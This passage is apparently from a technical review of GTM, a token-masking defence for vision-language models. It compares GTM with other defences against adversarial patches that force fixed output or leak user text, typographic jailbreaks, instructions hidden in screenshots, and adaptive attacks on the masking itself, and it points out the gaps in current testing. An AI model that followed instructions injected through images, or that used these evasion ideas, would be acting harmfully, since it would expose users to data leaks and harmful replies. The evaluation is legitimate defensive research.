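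The improvement is much larger for UMK, so the image probably matters more in that attack. However, a quarter of UMK attacks still succeeded against GTM, while CIDER stopped them all. Some JPS attacks, which also rely partly on text, succeeded against GTM as well.

Anyone who expects this kind of attack would need to protect the text as well, as the extended version of SAP does.

### Patches that can move

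GTM stopped every ImgHijack patch in a fixed position but did less well when the attacker optimised the patch to work in different positions:

| Attacker's goal | Patch size | No defence | ECSO | DiffPure | GTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Print a fixed sentence | 320 pixels | 48.18% | 21.82% | 0.00% | 13.64% |
| Print a fixed sentence | 400 pixels | 9.09% | 8.18% | 0.00% | 2.73% |
| Leak the user's text | 320 pixels | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
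| Leak the user's text | 400 pixels | 41.82% | 40.91% | 0.00% | 1.82% |

For the fixed sentence, more than a quarter of the attacks that worked without a defence still worked with GTM. This may be because a patch meant for any position can't depend on its exact alignment with the encoder's grid, so the attack could be less fragile.

Size is an equally plausible reason. The fixed patches were only 80 or 100 pixels wide. If the target was Qwen2-VL, as in the paper's printed ImgHijack examples, each token covers 28 by 28 pixels. A 100-pixel patch would cover about 13 tokens and a 320-pixel patch about 130, which leaves the attacker many more tokens after masking. The test changed size and movement together, so its results can't separate their effects.

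The undefended results are also erratic. The larger patch should be at least as useful to the attacker as the smaller one, yet its success rate for the fixed sentence was only 9%. For the leak, the smaller patch never worked. The optimiser clearly performed poorly, and a better one might get more attacks past GTM. DiffPure stopped all of these attacks, so it may be the safer choice for photographs where an attacker could control much of the scene, as long as the system doesn't need to read much text.

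### Instructions written in the image

The GTM paper reports no test on visible writing, and there is little reason to expect GTM to stop this attack, since a written instruction usually covers far more tokens than GTM removes. An attacker can also cover more tokens by enlarging or repeating the instruction.

Removing more tokens wouldn't solve the problem. When Wang and colleagues deleted the whole foreground, half of the jailbreaks still worked, and accuracy on the ScienceQA questions fell from 69.6% to 65.3%. They point out that this kind of jailbreak is a form of instruction-following, because the model has to understand the harmful content before it can act on it. The tokens that hold that content are often the ones the model would need to answer an ordinary question about the same picture.

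Screenshots are particularly hard to defend. A model that operates a computer has to read buttons, menus and messages, and a hostile instruction on a web page looks much like the rest of the text. High influence wouldn't distinguish the hostile text, since the text the user needs should be influential too. The defender has to decide whose instructions the model may follow, which a saliency score can't determine.

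Other defences are better suited to harmful writing in images. SafePTR stopped nearly all FigStep attacks by attackers who weren't trying to evade it. A separate safety filter can also help, but it adds processing time. When SAP was used with the pruning method TRIM, adding the filter LLaVAGuard lowered FigStep's success rate from 47.8% to 35.8% and raised the processing time from 57 to 162 milliseconds.

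### Attacks that only need a wrong answer

In all of GTM's tests, the attacker tries to make the model produce a particular result, such as a fixed sentence, a leak or a harmful reply, and fails if the model produces a different output. Many attackers would be content with any mistake. For example, someone might want a shop's system to misread a product label without caring what it reads instead.

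In what Malik and colleagues call an untargeted attack, the attacker tries to make the correct answer less likely without aiming for a particular wrong one. Masking must then restore the correct answer, not only disrupt the attack. Zhang and colleagues report how often attackers reached their goals and how well the defended model handled clean images, but not how accurately it answered questions about attacked images.

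GTM will probably work poorly against CAGE, because CAGE did the most damage to the full model when it distorted hundreds of tokens, and GTM would leave most of those in place.

An attacker who knows about the defence could also try to make GTM remove tokens that the model needs, by making them look more influential than the rest. GTM sometimes removes such tokens even from clean images. Nobody seems to have tested this attack against GTM, but random noise alone was enough to disrupt attention rankings in the experiments by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues.

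GTM removes too few tokens to erase a large object, but it could much more easily erase a price tag, a distant road sign or one line of a form. For systems that mainly need correct answers under attack, there is better evidence for using an adversarially trained encoder or small random shifts of the image.

### Who can use it, and what remains untested

Like GTM, SAP needs access to the model's internals because it reads and changes attention weights. Customers of a closed model can use neither method, so they have to rely on defences applied to the input image or the model's reply.

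Independent operators can add GTM to an open model, but attackers also have the weights and can test their attacks against the full defence. The owner of a closed model is in a stronger position because attackers can't compute its gradients, but no one has published results for GTM in that setting.

GTM's three test models have only 4 to 7 billion parameters, and SAP's main results come from LLaVA-1.5-7B alone. DTR was tested on larger models, and its benefit on one of them, Llama 4 Scout, was small. GTM's results may not carry over to much larger models.

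GTM may also miss attacks on models that reason at length before they answer. It scores the tokens just before the model writes its first word. In a reasoning model, that word may come hundreds or thousands of words before the answer, and the tokens that influence the start of the reasoning may not be the ones that matter later. An operator could recalculate the scores as the model writes, but this would require more gradient calculations.

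No outside group seems to have published a test of GTM yet. The main results for SafePTR and DTR also come from the teams that designed them. In 2019, Carlini and colleagues estimated that for every ten papers proposing a new defence, only one set out to re-test existing ones.
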